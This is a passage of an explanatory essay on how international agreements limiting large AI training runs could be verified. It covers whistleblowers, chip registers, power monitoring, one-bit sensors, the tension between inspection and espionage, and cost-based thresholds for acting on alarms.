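People can report what no sensor covers, such as a secret site or a plan to deceive inspectors. Large AI projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published contributor list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most builders, suppliers and maintenance staff.

If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. An operator therefore has a strong reason to keep the group small and choose loyal members. Fear of punishment can also silence everyone at once, in which case their chances of reporting are not independent.

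Baker and colleagues suggest that a formal programme could require the operator to send relevant employees regularly to a building that the verifier secures, because ordinary anonymity software is little help to an employee whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is under a camera. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation. Employees could also read the operator's declarations about their own work and point out errors, which would help people who had unknowingly contributed to a violation.

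Money can also motivate whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and paid about $600 million in 2023. Because rewards also encourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the verifier can confirm a report independently, a caution that Curveball's case supports.

The verifier interviews people who should know the same facts and looks for contradictions between their answers. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could easily abuse them.

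Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, but Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear. The second view is easier to defend for agreements between rival states, because the successes come mostly from countries where a whistleblower can go to court. Human sources may also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people would know what a company is doing.

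### What a verifier could have within a year

Scher and Thiergart's report of November 2024, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a catalogue of mechanisms with a rough feasibility rating and development time for each. A selection shows the pattern:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of who owns which chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images of construction | High | Under 1 year |
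| Inspectors who count and identify chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Records of every training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow links between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Adding up verified chip-hours | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Power and similar readings, compared with supervised recordings | High | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by the speed of their replies | High | 2–4 years |
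| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Most of the measures that could be ready within a year require the operator to keep records or let people in. Those that would take longer to develop would mostly let a verifier learn something with less access, or without reading secrets. An early scheme would therefore probably be intrusive.

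The ratings describe how easily someone could set up a mechanism, not how well it would catch a cheat. Satellite images are rated highly feasible, but according to the same entry they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. An operator could start recording its training runs within months, but a verifier may need years before it can check those records by repeating the work. Some estimates are also out of date. Kimpson has since tested supervised recordings on a single chip, and Nvidia's software can already infer which country a chip is in.

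Scher and Thiergart want the combined scheme to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would, because a state might spend billions on cheating. The most effective disguises in the power experiments made training take only about two to four times as long. Power monitoring alone therefore falls far short of that standard, though Scher and Thiergart think weaker measures can still be useful in combination.

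### More assurance, fewer secrets

Adding layers of verification may make an agreement harder to reach. Daley starts from work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's facilities to judge compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Missile silos are large, fixed and used for little else, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

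Data centres are large and visible, but the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. According to Daley, an inspector who checks whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites work on national security.

Daley argues that this can turn into a loop:

1. A state fears spying and restricts what the monitors can see.
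2. The restrictions leave doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, and the fear of spying grows.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily make monitoring data safer for a state to share, since software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets in it. The state also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored data ten years from now.

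One reply is to let the verifier own the sensor but have it report only yes or no. Such reports could hardly leak a model's weights. A one-bit verdict every five minutes adds up to 105,120 bits a year, or about 13 kilobytes. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so copying it out this way would take more than 10 million years. But Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to leak an algorithm. Reporting one verdict a day would reduce the total to about 46 bytes a year.

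Strategic information is harder to protect. Daley points out that even a series of summary reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The sensor could report its results only once a month to reveal less, but then a warning might come a month late. The verifier would still need to know where the chips are, and a rival could use that information to choose military targets.

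The yes-or-no answer is also least useful when it raises an alarm, which is when the regulator most needs it, because it doesn't show whether the cause is a violation or an unusual but permitted job. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests could release more information to resolve the alarm, but the operator wanted to avoid that. Agreeing in advance on how much more the verifier may learn at each stage would reduce this problem but not remove it.

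Both sides also have to trust the device. As with network taps, Baker and colleagues propose designs that both sides examine, and add that the operator could take apart a random sample of the devices. For computers that analyse secrets, the verifier would secure the machines while the operator controlled everything that left the room. These measures are plausible but mostly untested against a capable state.

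The reply therefore addresses the fear of losing model weights much better than the fear of revealing military strength, and it does not address the third step of the loop at all. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban pointed out that a bomb in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. This was true, but it was uncertain how practical the method was, and the science could not determine how much risk a government should accept. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point to every hidden cluster they can imagine.

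Daley recommends joint tests of what each method detects and what it leaks, before governments commit to positions. As a precedent, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing concepts that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. AI would need a much faster version of this process, and Daley expects his proposals only to slow the loop.

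### Is a complete halt easier to verify?

Some of the tools may be unnecessary if the rule is simple enough. Scher and Thiergart rate an emergency shutdown of AI chips as highly feasible within a year. Chips without power cannot train anything, so a verifier could check the site's power supply, backup generators and perhaps thermal images, without having to tell training from inference or see any code.

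Permitted use is much harder to check, because an inspector cannot see what a running computer is doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks the secure features of recent Nvidia chips already make it possible, on a limited scale, to make credible claims about low-sensitivity work, but that doing the same for extremely sensitive work still requires serious investment.

Satellites and inspectors are probably sufficient to verify a halt at declared sites, but the verifier must still look for undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart think searching for data centres may work if only those with more than 50,000 chips matter, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A halt helps the search a little, because any working AI cluster would then be a violation and its operator could not claim to be serving customers.

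A halt would also be very disruptive. Switching off AI chips would interrupt useful services, and cutting the power to a whole building could stop computers that have nothing to do with AI. Slow links between groups of chips would be a compromise, since text inference could continue, but they might block services that produce images or video, which need more bandwidth.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology over which countries compete through chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a serious objection to the idea that a cap would bring security, but it does not show that chips cannot be counted. Daley takes a middle position in an August 2026 article, where he considers an agreement under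 which the United States and China would announce and monitor large training runs. This would reduce surprise without stopping development.

No public trial seems to have tested a combined scheme between rival states. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined that used secure hardware for confidential safety evaluations. The pilot provided useful experience, but its participants were cooperating. In 2026 the field was still largely holding workshops. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, to plan verification tools for international agreements.

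Public funding figures are small and somewhat old. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for secure processors that would monitor AI chips, and an expected $2 to 10 million, announced in 2025, for hardware mechanisms in general. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, $4.1 million would pay for about 0.1 MW, enough for roughly 60 of the regulator's 50,000 chips.

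### What to do with an alarm

An unresolved alarm is a reason to collect more evidence, ideally from a different source. Repeating the same test reduces the effect of random noise, but each repetition is another chance for a false alarm, so the regulator should decide beforehand how many times to repeat it and how to count the results.

The next step is to ask the operator for an explanation. An operator that broke the rules will offer one too, so the explanation should include something the regulator can check. If the operator says a batch of inference caused a suspicious rhythm in the meter readings, it could run the batch again while the regulator watches the meter. Baker and colleagues recommend that a permanent commission of experts from both sides handle such questions, as in earlier arms control agreements, so that a misunderstanding doesn't immediately become a public accusation.

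If doubt remains, the regulator can request a visit. It should first demand the hashes of the relevant logs and, if possible, keep its own meter running, because an operator can replace a training run within minutes. Speed also matters because, as Daley notes, a verifier that detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied learns of it too late to be warned. An agreement can make refusing a visit a procedural violation in itself.

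How much evidence each step requires depends on the cost of being wrong. The regulator should act when

odds of a violation > cost of acting against an innocent operator ÷ cost of failing to act against a guilty one.

Suppose that failing to act against a guilty operator does 100 units of harm, while an unnecessary question does 1, an unnecessary visit 10 and an unjustified penalty 200. The regulator should then ask a question when the odds of guilt are above 1 to 100, request a visit above 1 to 10 and impose a penalty above 2 to 1. With the two tests from the beginning, one alarm gives odds of about 1 to 12, which justifies a question but not a visit. A second, independent alarm raises the odds to about 1.3 to 1, enough for a visit but not for a penalty.

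The two sides will disagree about these costs, so it is better for them to set the thresholds before the first alarm. An operator might commit several small violations, each too uncertain to punish on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this. The regulator can also keep updating the odds that each operator has broken the rules, as long as it does not treat alarms that could share an innocent cause as independent evidence.
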